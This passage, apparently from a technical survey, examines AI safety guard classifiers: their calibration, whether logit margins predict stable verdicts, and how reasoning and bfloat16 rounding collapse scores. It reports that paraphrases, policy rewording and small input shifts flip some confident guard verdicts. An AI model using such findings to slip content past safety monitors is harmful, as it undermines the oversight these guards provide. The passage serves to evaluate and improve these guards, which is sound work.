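| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 90.6 | 82.3 | 11.8 | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6 | 83.2 | 12.6 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1 | 75.8 | 12.7 | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1 | 82.8 | 13.8 | 0.113 | 0.48 |

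Qwen3Guard has the best ranking and the worst ECE of these seven. Lek and colleagues also found that it had a substantially higher rate of overconfident errors (wrong verdicts with confidence above 90%) than LLaDA-Guard. An operator who sent only low-confidence verdicts to a human reviewer would miss those errors.

LLaDA-Guard's average ECE of 8.75% is the lowest of the 13 guards, but it came first on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI Moderation its ECE was 16.0%, more than twice Llama Guard 3's 7.1%. Lek and colleagues also ran the same trained model as an ordinary guard that predicts the label. Its AUPRC and F1 were lower, but they did not report its calibration, so it's unclear how much of the ECE advantage comes from the new scoring method. The new method also takes more compute, because it runs the model six times instead of once, with three choices of hidden tokens for each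 of two labels.

Another approach is to leave the guard unchanged and train a second model to predict whether its verdict is right. Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) did this in *CorrectGuard* for three guards, treating the guards' scores as unavailable. The second model received a text and the guard's verdict, and in the fine-tuned versions its confidence came from the logits of two tokens, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect". To imitate a new service, the researchers trained on 12 datasets and tested on a thirteenth, repeating this until each of the 13 had been the test set.

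The best average ECE was 0.206, from a version of Microsoft's Phi-4 that judged the verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. Its probabilities were off by about 20 percentage points on average, but they still ranked the verdicts usefully, with an AUROC of 0.78 for telling right verdicts from wrong ones. Across all the second models, the AUROC went as low as 0.55, which is barely better than chance, so Faulkner and colleagues are generous in describing it as high.

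The ranking was good enough for some uses. The best second model for each guard could keep the highest-scoring 24% to 36% of verdicts with an error rate of at most 10%, compared with the guards' overall error rates of 33% to 44%. Someone who chose the cut-off by reading a score of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right would probably have exceeded a 10% error rate. Faulkner and colleagues advise choosing the cut-off from measured error rates instead.

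### How post-training changes confidence

Language models tend to be fairly well calibrated after pretraining, when they have only learned to predict text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises several studies in which later training on example answers and human preferences made calibration significantly worse. Mattei and Loureiro also say that reinforcement learning and written reasoning damage calibration. But fine-tuning directly on verdicts can improve it.

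*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of training three Qwen3 models to label prompts "Safe" or "Unsafe". Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trained the model to output the correct label immediately. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, let the model reason first and rewarded it only if the final label was right. Each method used 500 examples from OpenAI Moderation for training. The table shows accuracy and ECE, in percent, on the remaining examples.

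| Model | Before | SFT | GRPO | GRPO with a calibration loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 | 88.6 / 8.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 | 89.6 / 7.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 | 88.5 / 7.1 |

SFT gave much better calibration than GRPO but slightly lower accuracy. This pattern mostly held on XSTest, which neither method had used for training. GRPO lowered the ECE only by reducing the number of mistakes. For the 1.7B model, accuracy was 87.8% and ECE was 12.2%, exactly the error rate. This happens when every verdict has a confidence of about 1, so the confidence doesn't help find the mistakes.

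Reinforcement learning may not be the original cause here. Before this training, Yaldiz and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each prompt, and in 95% to 99.8% of them the label had a probability above 0.99, so there were almost no less confident answers for GRPO to reward. The SFT models also answered without reasoning, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with the effect of reasoning first.

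A further test suggests that the confidence comes from the reasoning. The researchers replaced the reasoning before a confident verdict with reasoning from another prompt that had ended in the opposite verdict. On OpenAI Moderation, 92% to 100% of the labels flipped, and their probabilities stayed very close to 1. The margin after the reasoning therefore measures how clearly the reasoning favors a label, and is little evidence of whether the reasoning is sound.

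Averaging over several rounds of reasoning may not recover much of the missing uncertainty, because a wrong verdict will usually be wrong again when the reasoning is resampled. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) sampled new reasoning from a guard for text and images, and only 2.5% of its text verdicts and 7.8% of its image verdicts changed.

There is more direct evidence from open-ended maths problems that reinforcement learning raises confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and found that its average confidence on competition problems rose during training. A measure of overconfidence also rose, from 0.312 to 0.362, even though accuracy improved.

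*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes an alternative to rewarding correctness alone, in which the model also states a confidence and gets more reward when that number is accurate. The method uses proper scoring rules, such as the Brier score, which give the best average score when the stated probability matches the true one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an average Brier penalty of 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. This trains the stated confidence, so a guard's margin would need its own loss.

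Yaldiz and colleagues add such a loss in the last column of the table. The verdict's label gets a target of 1 if the verdict is right, and both labels get 0.5 if it is wrong. This reduces overconfidence but can't remove it. If verdicts of a certain kind are right 80% of the time, their average target is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which is 10 points too high. At an overall accuracy of 89%, the same calculation gives a confidence of 94.5%, so even a model that matched the targets perfectly would have an ECE of about 5.5%. The measured 7.1% for the two larger models isn't far above that.

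*UniGuard* (2026) bases its confidence target on consistency instead. It presents each case to the guard in several formats, and the target for each version is the average probability the guard assigns to the correct label in the other versions. If the other two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, the target is 0.7, and a confidence of 0.98 would be too high. The training loss allows some tolerance around the target. A guard that has memorised its training cases could still give the correct label a probability of 0.99 in every format, which would make the target 0.99 too.

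### Objections to ECE

Most of the evidence above relies on ECE, which can be misleading in several ways. For example, it can fall even if the confidence scores don't improve, as with GRPO. *CorrectGuard* includes a baseline that gives every verdict 100% confidence. Its ECE for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b is 0.307, which is that guard's error rate, so a more accurate guard would get a lower ECE from the same useless score.

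Test sets with only one class make this worse. SimpleSafetyTests and Liu and colleagues' HarmBench prompts are all unsafe, so a guard that calls everything unsafe with near certainty has an ECE near zero on them. Contextual calibration pushed WildGuard toward calling everything unsafe. Its ECE fell from 4.4% to 0.2% on SimpleSafetyTests and from 6.3% to 0.1% on HarmBench, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI Moderation. An average ECE that includes one-class sets can therefore make a biased guard look better calibrated than it is.

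Overconfidence in one class can also cancel underconfidence in another. Suppose a guard gives 100 "blocked" verdicts and 100 "allowed" verdicts, all with confidence 0.9. If 80 of the "blocked" verdicts and all 100 "allowed" verdicts are right, overall accuracy is 90% and the ECE is zero, even though the "blocked" verdicts are overconfident by 10 points and the "allowed" verdicts are underconfident by 10. Static calibration error, one of three measures in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (2026), compares confidence with accuracy separately for each class, so it is 10% here.

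The same work uses adaptive calibration error, which puts an equal number of inputs in each bin. With bins of equal width, some can be nearly empty when most confidences are close to 1. Yaldiz and colleagues also put the same number of inputs in each bin but call the result ECE, so two papers that report ECE can have calculated it differently.

Small samples inflate ECE because chance makes the accuracy in each bin differ from the confidence. If a perfectly calibrated guard is tested on 60 texts, in six bins of 10 with a true accuracy of 80% each, its expected ECE is still about 10%. Liu and colleagues found that calibration depends on which chatbot wrote the response, but some of their groups were this small. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on 62 responses from Qwen and 37.3% on 59 from Koala. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, though it could explain many of the smaller ones.

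Unlike the Brier score, ECE also ignores how well the scores separate the classes. On a balanced dataset, a guard that always gives q = 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and a calibrated one that gives 0.9 or 0.1 has a score of 0.09. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) uses the Brier score alongside ECE for this reason. The drawback of the Brier score is that an improvement may come from better ranking, better calibration or both.

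Log loss is the measure most sensitive to confident mistakes. In Lek and colleagues' results, NemoGuard and Llama Guard 4 have nearly the same ECE, 12.6% and 12.7%, but their log losses are 0.50 and 1.69. The log loss for a wrong verdict is 2.3 at a confidence of 0.9 and 9.2 at 0.9999. ECE measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, which hardly changes between those two confidence levels.

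Published ECEs can differ even for the same guard and dataset. On OpenAI Moderation, Liu and colleagues report an ECE of 33.8% for WildGuard, while Lek and colleagues report 20.6%. On ToxicChat, the figures are 19.8% and 8.0%, respectively. Differences in prompt format, text truncation or binning might explain these gaps, and any of them could change ECE by more than the few points that separate most of the guards in either study.

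## Does a larger margin mean the verdict is harder to overturn?

How hard a verdict is to overturn depends on how far the input is from the nearest input with the opposite verdict. The logit difference instead measures how far the output is from a tie. In a linear classifier the two distances are proportional, but the ratio differs between models. In a deep network the ratio also differs between inputs.

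### Functional and geometric margins

Suppose a linear classifier has two input features, x and y, and blocks an input if

m = 3x + 4y − 5

is positive. At the point (3, 4), m is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20. This score is the functional margin. The geometric margin is the distance from the point to the boundary, which here is the line 3x + 4y = 5:

distance = |m| / |w|

The weight vector w = (3, 4) has length |w| = √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is 20 / 5 = 4. The nearest point on the boundary is (0.6, 0.8).

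Multiplying all three numbers in the formula by ten raises the functional margin at (3, 4) to 200 and |w| to 50, so the distance is still 4. The boundary doesn't move, because 30x + 40y = 50 is the same line as 3x + 4y = 5.

A different classifier, m = 0.6x + 0.8y + 1, gives the same point a functional margin of 6. But its weight vector has length 1, so the point is 6 units from the boundary. This verdict is therefore harder to overturn than the one with a margin of 20.

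Changing the offset moves the boundary. In the first classifier, changing it from −5 to +5 raises the margin at (3, 4) to 30 and the distance to 6. Changing the threshold also moves the boundary. If the operator blocks only when the margin m exceeds a threshold t, the distance is |m − t| / |w|. With the original offset of −5 and a threshold of 15, the point is 1 unit from a different verdict.

### Distance in a deep network

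A deep network has no single weight vector, but it has a local equivalent. The gradient of m lists how fast the margin changes as each number in the input changes, and its length, ‖∇m‖, is the fastest rate of change in any direction. This gives a first-order estimate of the distance, also called the gradient-normalised margin:

distance ≈ |m| / ‖∇m‖

If the margin is 6 and changes by at most 2 per unit of distance near the input, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is 3. Dividing all the logits by a temperature divides both the margin and its gradient by that temperature, so the estimate doesn't change. The same is true of anything else that multiplies all margins by a constant.

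The estimate fails when the slope changes between the input and the boundary. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, give the example m = 1 + x − 100x². At x = 0 the margin and the slope are both 1, so the estimated distance is 1. But the margin reaches zero at x = −0.095, less than a tenth as far away.

A nearly flat slope can make the distance estimate even more misleading. A soft-capped score of 30 · tanh(x / 30) is 28.9 at x = 60, where its slope is 0.071. Dividing the score by the slope gives an estimated distance of 409, but the true distance to the zero point at x = 0 is 60.

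To guarantee that small changes to the input won't overturn the verdict, we need a limit on the slope throughout a region. Suppose the margin m changes by at most L per unit of distance everywhere within a radius R of the input. Then no change smaller than both R and |m| / L can overturn the verdict. If m = 6, L = 2 and R = 1, then |m| / L = 3, but the guarantee only covers changes smaller than 1 because the limit on the slope may not hold further out. For a large language model, it is hard to find a value of L that is both valid and small enough to be useful.

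Dividing margins by a measure of sensitivity is an old idea. Support vector machines, popular since the 1990s, choose the linear boundary with the largest geometric margin. In 2017, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved an upper limit on a deep network's error on new data. The limit depends on the network's margins divided by a measure of how much its layers can magnify a change. In 2019, Jiang and colleagues used first-order distance estimates at several layers to predict how much worse a network would do on new data than on its training data. Neither paper addresses whether a particular verdict would survive a change.

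### Predicting which decisions flip

Du and Ma tested whether the gradient-normalised margin predicts flips better than the raw margin. They used models that generate text by gradually removing noise from a set of vectors and converting each vector to a token. They shifted the vectors by four fixed relative amounts, either in a random direction or in the direction that most quickly favours the strongest rival token, and recorded whether the chosen token changed.

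For shifts towards the rival, the normalised score predicted flips with an AUROC of 0.81 to 1.00 across nine model conditions, compared with 0.42 to 0.86 for the raw margin. But only the normalised score included the size of the shift. When Du and Ma included it with the raw margin too, the normalised score's advantage fell to between 0.004 and 0.075, and in four of the nine conditions it was too small to distinguish from zero.

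The test also favoured the normalised score because the shifts followed the same kind of gradient that the score uses. For random shifts of equal size at the same noise level, the score did better in three conditions, equally well in two and worse in one, and none of these differences was clear. Of 198 shifts shorter than the estimated distance to the boundary, 27 still flipped the token, so the score gave no guarantee.

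Among confident predictions, the margin may be almost no help in predicting which ones will flip. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, studied classifiers for tabular data such as credit records. They removed groups of related fields one after another and recorded how quickly the margin fell and when the prediction flipped. A score based on these measurements identified the confident predictions that flipped under random masking and noise with an AUROC of 0.915. The best of the other scores, which included confidence and margin, reached only about 0.51.

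Part of this gap comes from the design. Looking only at confident cases leaves little variation in confidence to rank by, and the winning score was computed by degrading the same groups of fields as the test. The result still shows that testing a prediction directly can reveal weaknesses that its confidence doesn't.

### Flips from rounding errors

A model's output can change even when the input doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

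Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, measured the effect of batching on five models that always picked the most likely token. On three maths and coding benchmarks, batching changed 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens, counting only up to the first difference in each text. Most changes happened when the top logits were nearly tied. Where a token changed, an average of 1.8 to 2.2 tokens, including the top one, had logits within 0.25 of the highest. Elsewhere the average was about 1.05.

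Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found an even sharper pattern in a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They compared 32,640 next-token predictions when each text was run alone and when it was run in a batch of 32. Only 62 predictions changed, all of them among the 1,405 whose top two logits were less than 0.05 apart. No predictions changed when each text was run alone twice, so batching caused the changes.

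However, the safe margin varies between models. Chu and colleagues' method recomputes a token in a slower but repeatable way whenever the top two logits differ by less than a threshold. The table shows the smallest threshold they tried that made every answer to a set of maths problems repeatable.

| Model | Largest measured change in a logit | Threshold needed | Tokens recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
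| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.52 | 1 | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.91 | 4 | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.13 | 4 | 15.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.21 | 8 | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 3.88 | 16 | 49.5% |

A margin of 3 was therefore enough for the smallest Llama model but not for Qwen2.5-7B. If one logit falls by 0.91 and the other rises by 0.91, the margin changes by 1.82, so a threshold of 2 should have been enough for Llama-3.1-8B. But it made only 98.3% of the answers repeatable, probably because some changes were larger than those in the calibration sample. The DeepSeek figure is harder to interpret. In about a tenth of that model's flips, the alternative token was not among the 50 most likely, which doesn't look like rounding breaking a near-tie.

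Making all the logits larger doesn't make the verdict less sensitive to rounding. In a model without output biases or a soft cap, doubling every output vector doubles both the margins and the rounding errors, so the same tokens flip.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried training the model to avoid near-ties by penalising small differences between its top two logits. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this reduced flips on school maths problems from 197 to 128, but accuracy fell from 35.9% to 33.1%. The median difference for the remaining flips stayed at 0.125, so the training made near-ties rarer but did not make the model more stable when one occurred.

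These experiments counted generated tokens, not guard verdicts. For a guard that gives its label first, rounding should matter mainly when the margin is close to the threshold. A guard that reasons first is more vulnerable to rounding, because one changed token can alter the reasoning that follows. With ordinary fine-tuning, switching between the two batch sizes changed at least part of 53.8% of the maths answers, which averaged 119 tokens. Many altered chains of reasoning would presumably still reach the same verdict, but a large margin at the label doesn't guarantee it.

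### Why distance is hard to define for text

One can change every pixel of an image slightly and measure the total change, but text changes by whole tokens, so no text lies halfway between the words "safe" and "unsafe".

The number of words edited doesn't measure how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "Do not mix these chemicals" reverses the advice, while a paraphrase can replace every word and keep the meaning. The smallest edit that overturns a verdict may therefore change the meaning enough that the verdict should change.

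Another option is to measure distance between the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The gradient is easy to compute there, but a small step along it usually ends at a vector that doesn't correspond to any token. The distances also depend on the model. If we double every token vector and adjust the later weights to compensate, all outputs stay the same but every distance doubles. Dividing the margin by its gradient therefore removes the output scale but adds an input scale, so the result still isn't comparable between two guards.

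### Flip rates under paraphrase

A more practical test is to reword texts without changing their meaning and count how often the verdict changes. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) did this for six guards in *Guarding the Meaning*. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote responses to prompts from ToxiGen, a hate speech dataset. It then paraphrased each response several times and discarded those paraphrases it judged to have a different meaning.

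The table shows the percentage of responses for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. "Confident" means that the original verdict had a probability of at least 0.75, equivalent to an absolute margin of at least 1.1.

| Guard | Confidently unsafe | Ambiguous | Confidently safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 |
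| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 |

Small changes to an input have overturned verdicts with large margins. Paraphrasing overturned at least a third of the confident "unsafe" verdicts but fewer than 1% of the confident "safe" ones, so two verdicts with margins of the same size can differ greatly in stability depending on the sign of the margin.

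Values such as 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that few responses were in the "confidently unsafe" group, so the exact rates may be imprecise. The rates also rise with the number of paraphrases. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, 15 paraphrases would give a 54% chance of at least one change.

Some paraphrases also changed the meaning. Rewording "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access" moved Llama Guard 3's probability of "safe" from 0.21 to 0.90. But the second sentence allows authorised people in, so a different verdict could be reasonable. When Pinneri and Louizos tested the filter on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted met their standard for equivalence. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92%, but the filter then missed more than 93% of the equivalent pairs.

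Grouping verdicts by confidence also makes guards harder to compare, because rescaling a guard's confidence changes which responses fall in each group. After temperature scaling, the flip rate for ShieldGemma's ambiguous verdicts fell from 50% to 3%. Pinneri and Louizos treat this as an improvement in consistency, but temperature scaling can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, so the same paraphrases still caused flips and only the grouping changed. An overall flip rate avoids this problem, as does grouping responses by the rank of their margins.

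A guard that calls everything safe never flips, so a low flip rate isn't enough on its own. Pinneri and Louizos trained guards to give all paraphrases of a response the same score. Using the average score as the target reduced flips but made the guards favour "safe" and lowered their accuracy. A more cautious target cut Llama Guard 3 8B's flip rate, averaged over the three groups, from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised its accuracy on a separate benchmark from 72.5% to 74.5%. The gain didn't fully carry over to unfamiliar styles, such as legal language and pirate talk, where the flip rate for the same guard's confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6.5% to 10.0%.

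Other guards were much more stable in a different test. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested 19 guards that judge the actions of AI agents. They reworded the user's request in six ways in English and made a placebo version that changed only the spacing. For general-purpose models acting as guards, each rewording changed verdicts at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the placebo did. The four purpose-built guards averaged 1.3 to 3.5 points above the placebo. These rates count each reworded request separately, which gives lower numbers than counting whether any of several paraphrases caused a flip. The action being judged also stayed the same, so the guards had less reason to change their verdicts.

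Rewording the guard's instructions can also change its verdict. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that one judge model became more or less strict when the description of its role was reworded without changing the meaning. In an example from *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), changing "must not" to "is prohibited from" in the policy flipped a Claude Haiku model's confident verdict from unsafe to safe. The same paper doesn't count every flip as a failure. In another example, a judge confidently blocked a borderline marketing email under a strict policy and confidently allowed it under a lenient one, correctly following the change in policy.

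## When do margins become too coarse to rank by?

Margins are too coarse to rank by when harmless texts tie with unsafe ones at the highest scores, because no threshold can separate tied texts. Rounding causes some of these ties. Letting the model reason before its verdict can cause many more, because it pushes almost every score to one extreme or the other.

### Rounding the logits

Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two. It is 0.0625 between 8 and 16, 0.125 between 16 and 32, and 0.25 between 32 and 64.

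Suppose a guard model's exact logits for "unsafe" and "safe" are 22.31 and 19.27 on one text, and 22.20 and 19.30 on another. The margins are 3.04 and 2.90. In bfloat16, both pairs round to 22.25 and 19.25, so both margins become 3 and can't be used to rank the two texts. If both logits always lie between 16 and 32, only 17 different margins are possible from 3 to 5. Logits closer to zero give finer margins. If the "safe" logit were 0 and the "unsafe" logit were 3.04 or 2.90, the margins would remain different after rounding, because neighbouring bfloat16 values near 3 are about 0.016 apart.

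Converting the final hidden state and the two labels' output vectors to 32-bit numbers before the dot product breaks the ties and takes very little compute for two tokens. Converting the logits afterwards doesn't restore the lost digits. The added digits from the earlier conversion aren't fully reliable, because the model's previous layers rounded their results too. In Chu and colleagues' batching tests, the largest changes in a single logit ranged from 0.5 to 4.2 across models, so a difference of 0.1 between two margins may not recur in a second run.

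### Rounding the probability

The largest bfloat16 number below 1 is 0.9961, so any probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1. This threshold corresponds to a margin of ln 511, or about 6.2. Other formats also round probabilities to 1, but at larger margins.

| How the software stores q | Margin above which q becomes exactly 1 |
|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 6.2 |
| Text file with four decimal places | 9.9 |
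| 32-bit number | about 17 |
| 64-bit number | about 37 |

The binary formats have no such problem near 0, where their numbers are much closer together. A margin of −20 gives q = 0.000000002, which even bfloat16 can represent approximately. Rounding q therefore makes the highest scores identical while keeping the lowest ones distinct, but a guard with a strict threshold needs to distinguish the highest scores.

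It is better to store m than q. Margins of 18 and 25 are easy to tell apart in any of these formats, and q can be calculated from them at any time. A q of exactly 1 is not enough to recover the margin.

### Why strict thresholds suffer most

Suppose a test set has 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 harmless texts, and q is exactly 1 for 600 of the unsafe texts and 20 of the harmless ones. Blocking every text with q = 1 gives a recall of 60% and a false-positive rate of 2%. Any stricter threshold blocks nothing, so if the operator allows a false-positive rate of at most 1%, recall is zero.

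Suppose the stored margins would have ranked all 600 unsafe texts above the 20 harmless ones. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate would then be at least 60%. Breaking all the ties correctly would raise the AUROC by only 0.006, because the tied texts form just 600 × 20 = 12,000 of the million pairs and each tie already counts half.

Software can also hide the problem by drawing a straight line between neighbouring points on the ROC curve. In this example it would report a recall of 30% at a false-positive rate of 1%, which a guard could achieve only by blocking a random half of the tied texts.

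### What APIs return

Someone who runs an open model can read every logit, but the provider of a hosted model decides what users can see. Under OpenAI's current reference page, *Create chat completion*, users can request up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position. The response may contain fewer, and parameter support varies between models. The limit was five in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). For Google's models, the range is 1 to 20 according to the documentation of LangChain, a software library that connects to many providers.

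Reasoning models are less predictable in whether they return log-probabilities. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users quote an error message from earlier GPT-5 models saying that reasoning models don't support them. One user found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 did return them for the chosen token, but that asking for two or more candidates caused a server error on all of these except GPT-5.1. A later post reports that 20 candidates worked on GPT-5.4 but not on GPT-5.4 mini. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who had switched reasoning off got log-probabilities for classification labels, but got only an empty list after turning on Structured Outputs, which forces the answer into a fixed format.

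OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists "low" as the model's lowest reasoning setting, whereas OpenAI lists a "none" setting for GPT-6.1 Terra. If log-probabilities still require reasoning to be off, a margin can't be computed for Astra. This conclusion rests on users' reports and an inference from the settings, so a test request is the only safe check.

The winning label's log-probability alone gives only a lower bound on the margin. If "unsafe" has a log-probability of −0.105, its probability is 0.90, so "safe" has at most 0.10 and the margin is at least ln 9 = 2.2. For large margins, nearly all the information is in the losing label's log-probability. At a margin of 10, with no probability on other tokens, the two log-probabilities are −0.00005 and −10.00005.

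### When the label follows a written conclusion

When Yaldiz and colleagues swapped the reasoning, nearly every label flipped, so a margin measured after the reasoning mostly reflects the conclusion of that reasoning. A guard model that has just written "this request seeks help with hurting someone, so it is harmful" is almost certain to output "unsafe" next, even if the case was doubtful.

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tracked how confidence built up during reasoning by cutting off the reasoning after each token and reading the label probabilities. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%, which moves the margin from −2.3 to 4.6. The average probability of "unsafe" over harmless texts that the models wrongly flagged also rose steadily towards certainty. Some rise was inevitable because these texts all ended with an "unsafe" verdict,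 but that verdict didn't require a probability so close to 100%.

Na measured the scores of a 3-billion-parameter guard model for text and images that reasons before giving its verdict. The model put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, and it kept only about 10% of its recall at a false-positive rate of 1%. Na's own ResponseGuard, which gives a score without reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after fitting one temperature. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when the least confident half of cases was set aside.

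The two guards share a training dataset but differ in backbone (the underlying pretrained model) and training objective, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the reasoning. ResponseGuard's final layer also limits its margin to between −10 and 10, which may help keep its scores graded. Na ran everything in bfloat16. If the software also stored probabilities in that format, rounding could have produced some of the scores of 1, but not the scores of 0.

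*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) reports a similar result from a text-only comparison of LeanGuard, a classifier with 395 million parameters, and GuardReasoner-1B, which reasons before classifying. Their average F1 scores were close, at 82.9% and 82.1%, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard had a recall of 44.8% and GuardReasoner 10.1%. Na argues that the scale of the scores can't explain this gap, because rescaling leaves the ranking unchanged. That is true of strictly increasing rescaling, but rounding creates ties, so stored margins might have narrowed the gap. The two guards also differ in design. Na trained one model both with and without reasoning, but compared the two versions only on F1.

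### The same model with and without reasoning

Chegini and colleagues' main experiment comes closer to isolating the effect, because they ran each model with and without reasoning. For the runs without reasoning, they added the opening of a formatted answer to the prompt and immediately read the logits of "Safe" and "Unsafe". For the runs with reasoning, they let the model finish its reasoning before reading the same two logits. The safety tests covered nine sets of prompts and responses. One of the models was a Llama-3-8B they had fine-tuned on safety examples with written reasoning.

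The table shows averages weighted by dataset size, in percent. The last column comes from averaging the scores of the two modes.

| Model | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | Recall, reasoning | Recall, both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | 80.0 | 77.7 | 31.8 | 29.5 | 31.9 |
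| Llama-3-1B | 54.5 | 65.8 | 21.7 | 3.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.6 | 78.9 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 79.4 | 81.9 | 32.6 | 30.4 | 33.9 |

Reasoning lowered strict recall in every row, but by widely varying amounts. Recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8% in the fine-tuned Llama model, the result Chegini and colleagues emphasise, but by only 2.3 points in the same model without fine-tuning. Training on written reasoning therefore seems to account for much of the loss, at least for this model.

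Some results were far worse than the averages. On HarmBench responses, the fine-tuned model with reasoning caught 89.0% of the unsafe texts at the ordinary threshold of 0.5, but it also blocked 44.1% of the harmless ones. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 0.4% of the unsafe texts.

Rounding can't be the whole cause. Chegini and colleagues also plotted the log-odds for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and found that reasoning stretched the distributions of both classes and gave more harmless texts very high scores. Storing m separates texts that rounding has merged, but it can't lower the score of a harmless text that the guard has confidently classified as unsafe.

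Chegini and colleagues found an exception when they tested whether models could spot answers that a source document doesn't support. On CovidQA, a set of medical questions, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model's false-positive rate was only 2.4% even at the ordinary threshold, so there were few confident mistakes to exclude to reach 1%.

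### Reading the verdict before the reasoning

The remedy that takes the least compute is to read the margin first and have the model write its reasons afterwards, if anyone needs them. The reasoning guard for text and images that Na tested took about 10 seconds and 238 tokens to reach a verdict, while ResponseGuard took 68 milliseconds.

Leaving out reasoning may reduce accuracy, but the evidence conflicts. In Na's text-only study, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had an F1 of 81.4% with or without reasoning. But *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), which also kept the base model and training data fixed, found that reasoning helped, especially on harder benchmarks such as OpenAI Moderation. The table above shows both gains and losses.

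Averaging the scores from both modes recovered nearly all of the strict recall in the table, and on CovidQA it reached 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. But it still requires a full round of reasoning for every text.

Changing the prompt can also help a guard model that has to reason. When Chegini and colleagues told QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain, its strict recall on ToxicChat rose from 21.5% to 40.1%. Skipping the reasoning still gave better overall results across the datasets.

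### Averaging over several chains of reasoning

Another remedy is to sample the reasoning several times and average q. If each run gives a q near 0 or 1, the average of five runs will be close to one of six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. More runs give a finer scale. When Del and colleagues sampled more answers to each maths problem, the AUROC of agreement rose from 0.71 with two samples to 0.76 with five and 0.79 with eight. Adding the model's stated confidence raised the eight-sample AUROC to 0.88.

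Guards may gain much less. When Na resampled the vision guard's reasoning five times per text, two runs on the same text gave different verdicts 2.5% of the time. In a four-to-one split, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree, and in a three-to-two split, 6 of 10 do. So only about 4% to 6% of texts can have had a split. The rest got the same verdict in all five runs and would still be tied at the extremes. In the text-only study, a majority vote over several runs changed 5.1% of verdicts.

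Suppose such a guard wrongly blocks 10% of harmless texts and its five runs split on 6% of them. Even if every split is a false alarm, 4% of harmless texts still get five "unsafe" verdicts, which is too many for a false-positive rate of 1%. Five runs also take five times as much compute, and about 50 seconds per text for this guard if they run one after another.

### Using the whole distribution over a graded scale

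When a judge grades texts from 1 to 9, averaging the grades weighted by their probabilities can separate texts that share the same most likely grade. Suppose the judge gives one text a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9, and another a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely grade is 8 for both, but the averages are 8.4 and 6.8.

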